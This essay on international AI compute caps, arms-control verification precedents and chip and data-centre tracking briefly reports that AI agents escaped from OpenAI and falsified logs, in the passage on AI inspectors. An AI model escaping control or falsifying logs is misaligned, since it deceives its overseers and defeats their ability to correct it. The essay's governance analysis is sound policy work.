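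To fix this, the same paper suggests rules that cover every system above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and any above about 10^24 whose later training lets it benefit from heavy inference. That seems sensible, but it requires inspectors to judge what the later training was for. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and California's Senate Bill 53 at 10^26. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that all the existing regimes it surveys base their duties on training compute, not inference. Caputo (2025) anticipated this problem in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, when companies first turned to inference-time reasoning.

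Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, poses a different problem because it can take little computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that this is true of the extra training that teaches a model to use inference well. Developers would also have many models to start from, since 50 to 100 had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with public weights. Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that predate the treaty. A developer might try to evade this cap by splitting the work into several runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, so the treaty would have to count them together. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of running the model, which makes it harder to distinguish from ordinary use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns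 that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules.

Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, passes on much of a large model's ability at a small fraction of its cost. Aguirre counts the compute used to train the larger model towards the smaller model's total, and likewise adds fine-tuning to the total of the model it started from. This is the right principle, but inspectors would need to know where the training data came from, which they cannot learn from the chips. Scher and colleagues' draft would give inspectors the code and data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, but not for smaller runs.

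A training run need not happen in one place. Developers normally keep the chips for a run together because the chips exchange data constantly, but newer methods need much less exchange. Rahman's simulations suggest that training spread over many small sites could exceed every existing or proposed cap, at extra cost, though they extrapolate far beyond the largest published run of this kind. Scher and Thiergart infer that monitoring may have to cover relatively small data centres, and that tracking chips is more promising than looking for buildings. A treaty should therefore define a run by the model it produces, wherever the chips are. It could also give each owner a budget for all operations over a period, as Barnett describes, with 10^21 FLOP a month as an example. Dividing a run into pieces would then be pointless, unless the owner could also split into several owners, each with its own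 budget.

### What would justify a number

The best limit to draft today would be a cap on all the computation used to produce a model, including later training and the training of any model it learned from. Registration of chip clusters would support the cap, and capability tests would govern training runs between the monitoring threshold and the ban. *Beyond Training* treats compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen for models that may be highly capable, and they can't be relied on for much more than that. The number should go in an annex that the parties can revise quickly.

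She would still have no good evidence for any particular number. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce especially dangerous capabilities. The most useful study would take models trained with 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, give each the best available further training and plenty of inference compute, and record the smallest total compute at which a specified dangerous ability appears. Repeating the study every six months would show how fast that total falls. A treaty needs this rate, g, and none of the published estimates measures it.

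Suppose the first round found that models could carry out AI research unaided from 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the second put the threshold at 2 × 10^25. The compute required would have fallen 2.5-fold in six months, or a little over sixfold in a year. At that rate, it would reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 20 months. If the parties could agree on a new number within a year, the cap would be worth having. If they needed four years, as they might when every change requires ratification, the cap would be obsolete for more than half of that time.

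The study should also report how much models with the same compute total differ in capability. If one developer gets from 10^24 FLOP what others get from 10^25, the cap has to be low enough to constrain the most efficient developer. For inference, the researchers would need to find out whether gains on dangerous tasks level off as compute increases, and at what amount. A separate experiment could give several research teams a small, fixed number of operations and measure how quickly their methods improve. This would test Barnett's conclusion under the scarcity a treaty would create.

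The recommendation would no longer hold if a model that anyone can already download became dangerous after less than 10^23 FLOP of further training, because even the strictest of the four proposals would come too late. The parties would then have to control who runs models as well as who trains them, which Scher and colleagues expect to require much more invasive inspection.

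## Which arms control verification methods carry over to AI

Whatever number the parties put in the annex, each will want to know whether the others are keeping to it. Governments have been checking one another's weapons for more than half a century. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined that record to see how much of it an AI treaty could use, and was cautiously hopeful about rules for AI that needs thousands of specialised chips. (Baker did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI, a company that such a treaty would affect.)

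Every verification method depends on some physical fact about the weapon. If AI lacks the corresponding fact, the method will fail however good the inspectors are. An AI agreement might try to control chips, weights or algorithms, meaning the methods developers use to train and run models. Chips are physical objects, but weights are stored as a file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket drive. An algorithm may be a page of mathematics or an idea in somebody's head.

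### Satellites and other national technical means

The first arms limits between the United States and the Soviet Union, the SALT I agreements of 1972, capped missiles and missile defences. The Soviets had refused inspections for fear of espionage, so each side checked the other mainly by satellite. This was enough because missile silos are large, slow to build and easy to recognise from above. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also limited weapons that were hard to hide. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

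Later treaties made satellite monitoring easier. They forbade the parties to jam satellites or put nets over mobile missiles, and sometimes required them to open roofs so that satellites could see inside. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, recalled that the rule against interfering with monitoring was one of the earliest and easiest points to settle. Scher and colleagues put a similar rule in their draft AI treaty, and it may be one of the least controversial provisions there.

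Like missile silos, large data centres are hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably know where most of them are. But while counting silos in satellite images gives roughly the number of missiles, a data centre's size and cooling equipment give only a rough idea of how many chips it could hold, and don't show what those chips are computing. A small cluster in an ordinary office may not be visible to satellites at all.

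Nuclear test bans rely on signals that travel much further. A worldwide network of about 300 stations monitors for shock waves and airborne radioactive particles, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests. A training run produces heat, but nothing that a station in another country could detect, and weights and algorithms give off no signal of their own.

### Data exchange and on-site counting

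The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. START I (1991) and New START then reduced the long-range ones. Under all three, each side gave the other a list of its missiles by type and location and kept it up to date. Each side also sent inspectors to some of the other's listed sites at short notice, up to an annual quota that ranged from 10 to 28 visits. The inspectors mostly counted and measured items and read serial numbers. START I alone involved hundreds of inspections in its first few years, according to Scher and colleagues.

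At three missile plants, the two countries went further and posted 30 monitors to live nearby. The monitors did not enter the plants, but they checked everything leaving them that was large enough to be a banned missile.

The lists were useful even if a state lied in them. A single visit can disprove a false figure for one base, whereas a rival would have to know about most of the country's bases to disprove a false national total. Suppose a state lists 100 sites and lies about ten of them. If inspectors choose 18 sites at random, which was New START's annual quota, they have an 88% chance of visiting at least one of the ten.

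Inspectors can keep track of missiles because they are separate objects that nobody can copy. Chips are too, and a manufacturer can give each one a serial number. But chips are much smaller and more numerous, so inspectors would have to check samples. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests visiting only the largest clusters and examining randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring equipment. This would also limit what inspectors learn about the owner's business.

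Counting declared items, as inspectors do with missiles, does not work for algorithms or model weights. Algorithms offer nothing to count. An inspector could confirm that a declared copy of a model's weights is where the state says it is, but a second copy might be anywhere. Making that copy costs almost nothing, whereas a hidden second missile costs about as much as the first.

### Nuclear accounting, seals and cameras

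The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material from their power plants and laboratories to make them. Each state declares its nuclear material, and the operator of each facility keeps accounts. Inspectors then check whether the accounts balance:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

Inspectors seal containers and install cameras so that they don't have to measure everything again at each visit. If the seal is intact and the camera has recorded no movement, the previous measurement still holds.

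The International Atomic Energy Agency bases the intensity of its inspections on two goals. The quantity goal is to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", the agency's estimate of the material needed for one nuclear weapon (8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). The timeliness goal is to detect that loss before the state could turn the material into a bomb, which means within one, three or twelve months, depending on how much processing the material still needs. For the most sensitive material, the agency designs its sampling to give a 90–95% chance of detection. Critics say a bomb could need only an eighth to a half of the official quantity.

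Material accounting works because matter doesn't appear or vanish. The same is true of chips, which are easier to account for than plutonium because they can be counted individually, while plutonium has to be measured. If a plant processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, as much as 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could be missing without anyone being sure.

It is harder to say what a significant quantity of chips would be. One candidate is the number that could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP before the next inspection. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier example of 20,000 chips, the numbers are:

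| Time between inspections | Chips needed for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| One month | About 960 |
| Three months | About 320 |
| Twelve months | About 80 |

The significant quantity of plutonium is eight kilograms, however often inspectors visit. For chips, it depends on the time between inspections, because stolen chips can do more training the longer they run undetected. If inspections are yearly rather than monthly, a theft one-twelfth as large poses the same threat. The cap on training compute also has to fall as training methods improve, which lowers the significant quantity further.

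Seals are also less useful for chips than for plutonium, because a chip can keep computing behind a seal. A camera can show that the chip is still in its rack, but not whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model. To tell the difference, inspectors would need evidence about the computation itself. For chips that a state has promised to switch off and store, seals should work about as well as they do for plutonium.

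Accounting does not work for model weights, because copying them leaves the original in place and the records still balance after a theft. Copying two terabytes of weights over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than half an hour. Algorithms are even easier to pass on than weights.

Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under the IAEA's standard agreements. The agency's accounting for material at those sites may have deterred such attempts. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran instead built secret facilities, which the agency could not detect under those agreements. Some of Iraq's were in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting.

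### Inspections at short notice

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites that a state has not declared. Any member can request an inspection of any place on another member's territory, and the treaty organisation's executive council can block the request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land and may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, a total of five days.

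Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection of any site in that country. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), nobody has ever conducted one. A likely reason is that the accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

The IAEA has had more success with a similar power. After discovering in 1991 how close Iraq had come to a bomb, governments negotiated Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit almost any location in a country that accepts one, usually with 24 hours' notice. The agency still depends on national intelligence agencies to tell it where to look. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory. At three suspected sites in Iran, they found uranium particles that Iran had trouble explaining.

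Inspections announced in advance work if the evidence lasts longer than the notice period. Uranium particles stick to walls for years. Evidence of a large AI cluster would also outlast a five-day notice period. With eight chips in each server of about 130 kg, a cluster of 20,000 chips weighs about 325 tonnes, and even if the owner moved the servers out, the power lines and cooling pipes would remain. But 16 chips, the size at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring, fill only two servers, which could be driven away in a van before inspectors arrived.

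In a challenge inspection for AI, the host could delete or move model weights before the inspectors arrived. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets the host log off its computer systems during a challenge inspection to protect its secrets. This is reasonable when inspectors are looking for nerve agent, but AI inspectors would need to examine the computers themselves. To find an algorithm, they would have to rely on documents and on people willing to talk.

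### Getting a yes or no without seeing the design

Sometimes the owner cannot show inspectors what they need to check. If a state promises to dismantle 100 warheads, other states want to know that the objects it takes apart are warheads. Measuring the radiation from a warhead would help to prove this, but a detailed measurement could also reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier is a set of electronics placed between the detector and the inspector. It compares the measurement with a stored pattern or limit and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

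INF inspectors used a simpler version of this idea. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). In New START inspections, soft covers hid the details of the warheads while inspectors counted them. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on full information barriers from 1996 to 2002, but no treaty has yet used one to confirm that a warhead is genuine.

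Even with a suitable signal, both sides have to trust the equipment that measures it. The host worries that it secretly records the measurement, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to report compliance. One remedy is to build several identical units and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take home and dismantle.

Inspectors can check a warhead inside a closed container because nuclear material gives off radiation that passes through the container and is difficult to imitate. A chip gives off no comparable signal that distinguishes a permitted computation from a forbidden one. Engineers would have to build such a signal into the hardware or software, then show that the chip's owner couldn't forge it.

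An inspector could use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, to confirm that a company is running the same model that experts tested earlier. If the fingerprints of two weight files match, the files are almost certainly identical, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from the fingerprint. But changing a single weight changes the whole fingerprint, so inspectors couldn't use it to recognise a slightly altered copy. The hash also doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. A hash of an algorithm's code would be even less useful, because the owner could rewrite the code without changing the method.

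| Method | Fact it relies on | Chips | Weights | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | The weapon is large and recognisable from a distance | Large sites only | No | No |
| Data exchange and on-site counting | The weapon is a separate object that nobody can copy | Yes, at declared sites | No | No |
| Accounting, seals and cameras | Material is conserved and does nothing while sealed | Shows where chips are, not what they do | No | No |
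| Short-notice inspections | Evidence outlasts the notice period | Large sites only | No | Only through documents and interviews |
| Information barriers | The object gives off a signal that is hard to forge | Not yet | Only to confirm a known file | No |

### A treaty without verification

States would have few ways to detect violations of a ban on certain model weights or algorithms. The nearest precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. Germs are more like weights than like missiles, because the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon and a stockpile can be regrown from a single vial.

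The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its secret weapons programme anyway. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected for years that the military was responsible but could not prove it, and President Yeltsin acknowledged this only in 1992.

The convention was still worth having because it gave other states grounds for complaint, and most members appear to have complied. An AI ban on the same terms could be worth recommending if a single violation could do only limited harm, but not if the ban is meant to prevent superintelligence, because one violation might be enough to produce it.

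Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that the inspections would not catch violators and would put American biodefence and commercial secrets at risk.

### When inspection endangers the inspected state

Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare in large part because the access that proves a state is complying may also show its rival how to defeat it. Without that risk, fear of cheating should not stop two rivals from agreeing not to arm when doing so would save them money, because each could let the other's inspectors in.

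In their model, one state could secretly arm and the other watches for it. In each period, a secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it does not succeed, the other state detects it with probability τ. The effort costs k, success would be worth G to the cheat, and S is the most that the deal's benefits could be worth to it. Ignoring the discounting of future gains, the other state can deter cheating if

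(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

The left side is what the cheat can expect to lose, since the deal ends if its effort succeeds or is detected, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With the made-up values S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, the other state needs to detect at least 22% of failed efforts if the effort has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, and at least 63% if the chance is 20%. A state that could succeed faster would therefore have to be more open to inspection before others could trust it.

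A state will also refuse to reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or build up its own arms than to keep the deal. A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if the least openness that deters cheating is still safe for the inspected state.

Iraq after 1991 is their clearest case. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons, inspectors needed to enter his palaces and question staff in the office that hid his weapons programmes. The same office ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so Iraq obstructed the inspectors even after suspending its programmes. Washington took the obstruction as evidence of guilt.

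In the 1930s, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces for a different reason. It feared that revealing their weakness would make its promise to defend France look empty. In the later INF negotiations, the Americans first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories. The two sides settled on narrower access, including a sensor at one factory's exit that identified banned missiles without revealing technical details of the others.

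The arms races Coe and Vaynman study make up almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries, so the trade-off arose in some very important cases. This doesn't mean the trade-off caused 40% of arming.

AI makes it harder to verify compliance without exposing secrets, for two reasons. If a hidden project could succeed in weeks, inspectors need to see more. They might also copy a model's weights and leave with the model itself, whereas a spy who visits a missile factory may learn how to build a missile but still goes home without one.

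The trade-off looks mild for counting chips at commercial sites, because inspectors can count racks without touching the network and an ordinary commercial data centre contains fewer military secrets than a missile base. It looks severe for examining code or weights, although keeping inspectors out doesn't protect weights very well if IFP is right that state-backed thieves can already steal them. Military data centres could be difficult even to count, because their size and location may be secret.

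Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could help by revealing only whether a state is complying. The United States reportedly infiltrated the third party used for inspections in Iraq. Unlike a human inspector, an AI inspector could in principle be erased after examining a data centre's records and giving a one-word report. But both governments would first have to trust it, and the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI in July falsified logs.

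### Two objections to the comparison with nuclear weapons

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, point out that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. There is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings, but they have not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept.

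This objection is correct for a treaty about how models behave, but it does not apply to a limit on chips, because their number and power use are physical quantities. That is another reason to limit computation instead of behaviour. Fujimoto and Benz still want AI researchers to help develop arms control, and suggest that governments could meanwhile adopt measures that build confidence through openness without setting limits.

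In 2023, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison noted three differences between AI and nuclear weapons: companies lead AI development, AI is digital, and it changes faster than governments can negotiate. The first seems the least serious, because the IAEA already inspects privately owned power plants under agreements that oblige governments to give it access.

Tristan Volpe and Coe's co-author Jane Vaynman raise another objection in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and RAND, a US research organisation, commissioned the collection, whose general view is that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. The chapter builds on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), an article on technologies with both civilian and military uses.

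Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look alike, so inspectors would have to look very closely to tell them apart. But AI is also part of so many other systems that close inspection would reveal a great deal about those too. Nuclear technology is easier to inspect because it is part of few other systems, so a visit to a power plant reveals little about a country's army. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would fail if it tried to control general-purpose models.

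This is a strong argument against a treaty that allows civilian AI and forbids military AI. A cap on training runs doesn't need that distinction because it applies to hospitals and armies alike. Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers of the 1930s could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. That would have been easier to verify, but the cost to their economies might have been too high. A strict training cap has the same drawback because it would also forbid useful civilian models.

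Vaynman and Volpe also say that AI lacks the choke points that would let a dominant power enforce rules on everyone. They point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built competitive models despite American chip controls. But Baker finds the supply chain for advanced chips more concentrated than the nuclear one. They can both be right, because DeepSeek's success shows that a developer can do well with fewer chips, so a cap would have to be low, but it doesn't show that chips can't be counted.

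Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members might run military AI on special hardware or separate networks, or give it a digital watermark. They note that long-range missiles and space rockets once used similar launch sites, and became easier to tell apart when the superpowers moved the missiles into underground silos for military reasons. Companies might join the cartel to win government contracts or keep access to markets.

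The cartel might reduce suspicion about weapons, but it would not enforce a limit on frontier training. A state that wanted to hide a military system could leave off the watermark. Watermarks also would not restrain automated research at civilian companies.

### What has changed since Baker's study

Baker sees many similarities between nuclear and AI verification. Both involve equipment with peaceful uses, secrets that owners want to protect, and private companies as well as governments. In both, the checks have to withstand a state determined to cheat, and accounting for physical items helps. But in 2023 the dangers of AI were more speculative than those of nuclear weapons. AI has nothing like the uranium dust that revealed the Iranian sites, and nuclear inspectors never had to work out what a computer was doing. Baker leaves open whether AI inspections would be affordable and whether they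 could protect trade secrets, though a rough calculation suggests that inspecting data centres need not cost more than nuclear safeguards. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.

The strongest verification system in each of Baker's three groups of agreements (treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Soviet arms limits and test bans) has had no known major failure. This is encouraging, but few states have seriously tested those systems. Neither superpower is known to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than allowed under the treaties that included inspections. If a state had cheated successfully, outsiders might still not know.

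Baker recommends that engineers develop affordable ways to check chips without revealing secrets, and that governments set up a limited inspection system they can expand later. The IAEA, for example, began with research reactors before it covered all declared facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of the long-range missiles that mattered more. Legal flexibility also helped, because improvements that the IAEA could adopt by majority vote spread faster than those each country had to ratify.

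The danger now seems less speculative, since AI agents have attacked real companies, but the engineering needed for verification is unfinished. Scher and Thiergart think states with the political will could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even soon, but that most methods need years of research first. They list training across many sites and better algorithms among the main difficulties. Both weaken Baker's assumption that the dangerous work will need a very large number of chips.

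Much of the system that Baker held up as a model has collapsed. The INF, Open Skies and Conventional Forces in Europe treaties had already broken down when Russia suspended its participation in New START's exchanges in 2023, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences recounts in *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*. New START expired in February 2026.

This doesn't show that the inspections failed. The United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of testing a banned missile, which it had detected mainly by national technical means. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the two sides have to be open to a deal before it is worth asking how to enforce one.

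If they are, the adviser could propose an exchange of chip lists for the largest commercial data centres, with a few random visits a year and a right to add smaller sites by vote. Before asking for access to code or weights, she should commission a mock inspection at a working data centre. One team would try to hide a forbidden training run, while some of the inspectors would secretly try to steal the model. If the inspectors found the run and no one stole the model, she could recommend inspections with access to code or weights. If someone did steal the weights, she should recommend only counting chips, and set the cap assuming that nobody will see what the chips are doing.

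## Counting AI chips and finding undeclared ones

Even an agreement limited to counting chips must account for nearly all of them. Inspectors can check a state's list by visiting the sites on it, but a state that intends to cheat will leave a site off, so someone also has to search for undeclared chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every newly made chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that a state failed to declare when it joined. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the cap on training falls, because a cheat can break a lower cap with a smaller site, and smaller sites are harder to spot. Chips that inspectors already know about are as easy to watch under a low cap as under a high one, though the total cost rises because more owners could break the rules.

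If every new chip is monitored, the search for undeclared chips is a one-off job, because the hidden stock can't grow after the agreement starts. But that stock can become more dangerous with age, even as some chips fail. Suppose a fifth of the hidden chips fail within two years, while training methods improve threefold each year. The remaining chips could then achieve about seven times as much as the whole stock could at the start.

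### Following new chips from the factory

Almost every advanced AI chip depends on a few companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory.

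In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. The parties presume that any transfer outside the system is forbidden, and any factory that inspectors can't track must stop production. If tracking failed altogether, the parties could stop making new chips, because only a few plants would have to close. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible today. A much lower cap might make a small factory with cruder chips useful to a party that cheats, but the factory would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

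Inspectors can also compare the records of the different companies in the supply chain. Suppose each chip needs eight stacks of memory. If the memory makers ship 8.08 million stacks and the packaging plants produce a million chips, 80,000 stacks are missing, enough for 10,000 chips. Ordinary waste could explain a gap of 1%, so inspectors would have to see the broken parts as well as the paperwork.

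Inspectors also need to know that a chip stays where its owner registered it. On-site counts and cameras would show this, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could start using them immediately if they let inspectors in. A chip could also show roughly where it is by answering coded messages from servers around the world. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if a server gets the chip's answer within four milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 600 km from that server. This method relies on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from another machine, so it would probably need more secure chips than those in use now.

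The most important chip factories are in Taiwan, which China regards as part of its own territory, so Beijing might object to an agreement that treated Taipei as a party. One precedent for getting around this problem is the IAEA's arrangement with Taipei and Washington, under which it has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants for about half a century.

### Chinese production and smuggling

A system based on TSMC and its suppliers would miss chips made in China. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Foreign inspectors can't track chips from a Chinese factory unless China lets them in.

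For now, China produces few AI chips by American standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei could increase its AI chip production a hundredfold by 2027 and still not reach half of Nvidia's output. Memory is the main limit. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory at 73 times Huawei's in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. These ratios are relevant to who wins a race, but the absolute number of untracked chips matters more for an agreement, and 10,000 chips is a small quantity for either country's industry. The tracking system would therefore have to cover Chinese factories from the first day.

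Smuggling is a problem even for chips made by companies that cooperate. Epoch AI cites a highly uncertain estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips to China in 2024. Reports from 2025 suggest at least tens of thousands more. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could give Chinese companies nearly as much compute as their American rivals, but the estimated 2024 shipments alone could fill ten sites of 10,000 chips each.

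Export policy affects how easy chips are to count. The Council on Foreign Relations opposes selling Nvidia's H200 to China, because three million of them in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until at least 2028. That is a serious objection if the aim is to preserve an American lead. But licensed sales would help inspectors, because they leave a record of each chip's model, serial number and buyer, which smuggling does not. An agreement could let Chinese buyers purchase chips legally if they register every chip and admit inspectors. Smugglers would then lose most of their ordinary customers, and anyone who still bought from them would look more suspicious.

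### Tracing owners and locating buildings

Epoch AI has the best public count of AI chips already sold. Citing it, Koopmanschap and Barten say that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to an owner. These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than chips, because Epoch AI says that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Inspectors need to know the difference because they would count physical chips, and a million of Google's TPUv7 chips have the capacity of 2.3 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

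Of the other 4.5 million H100-equivalents, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit could be too low because it assumes that a hidden cluster would use chips with no known owner, when a government could also use chips that a well-known company had bought openly. An inspector who knows that a company owns 500,000 chips may still not know which buildings they are in.

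Fewer chips have a known location than a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of the total. That figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. Epoch AI's later estimates are much higher: *AI data centers* gives 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, and *Methodology* gives 46% on 3 December, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The located share roughly tripled in 13 months, even though Epoch AI had no inspection rights.

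Researchers have found data centres by starting with news reports, company announcements and building permits, then checking satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found them by looking for buildings like a known Amazon site in Indiana. They can also estimate a site's size from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity.

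Some estimates are less accurate. Epoch AI believes that four out of five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With an error of that size, a site estimated to hold 100,000 H100-equivalents could hold anywhere from about 71,000 to 140,000. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and says that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. Most of the sites it has found are in the United States, where builders have to file permits that are often public. It has also found some in China. Its *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, but Huawei was not hiding the site, and company disclosures contributed to the estimate.

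### How much a small counting error could hide

If inspectors counted China's 1.12 million H100-equivalents with an error of 1%, they could miss 11,200, more than enough for a hidden site of 10,000. An error of 0.1% could hide a site of 1,000, and an error of 0.01% could hide a site of 100. In the United States, whose five largest cloud and internet companies own over 70% of the world total, a site of 10,000 would be less than 0.1% of the national stock.

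Public estimates are far less precise than this. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Google's own chips at between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a difference of 1.4 million, or 140 sites of 10,000. Serial numbers and inspections would greatly reduce the error, but some would remain even if everyone was honest. Epoch AI says it counts most chips when the manufacturer delivers them, often to a company that assembles servers, and that installation can take weeks or months longer. Chips also wear out. If 2% of a million chips failed in a year, 20,000 would drop off the list, and the state could claim that any missing chip was among them. The parties should therefore have to hand over dead chips for inspectors to count and destroy.

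A good count of AI chips can limit the size of a hidden project. Only an almost perfect count could rule out a small one, so the parties would also have to search for undeclared chips.

### How small a site the searchers can find

Joshua Clymer tested how well a program could recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that his program found every site in the sample above 10 MW, which is about what 10,000 H100s consume. It missed all four smaller sites, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

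Koopmanschap and Barten explain this result by the way data centres get rid of heat. A site with 10,000 H100s needs a large cooling plant, although the building itself may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. The signs become more ordinary as the site shrinks:

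| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from above | Data centres worldwide with at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A cooling plant too large for an ordinary building of that size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Somewhere between the other two rows |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

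The last column uses 2023 estimates by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought they had probably missed some company-owned and Chinese facilities. If inspectors could make 1,000 visits a year, they could check every data centre above 10 MW within about 16 months. Checking every one above 0.1 MW would take 10 to 30 years. Small data centres are also harder to find in electricity records. A power company would notice a constant load of 10 MW, although it could also come from a factory or cryptocurrency mine. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 H100s.

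How much computing capacity a site can run on a given amount of power also depends on its chips. Epoch AI's estimates of power and capacity imply about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at Horinger and about 0.85 at Colossus 2, a Memphis data centre that Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists as the largest by computing capacity. A 10 MW site would therefore hold about 4,800 H100-equivalents with Horinger's chips and nearly 12,000 with Colossus 2's. As chips become more efficient, a site that is just large enough to spot will hold more computing capacity.

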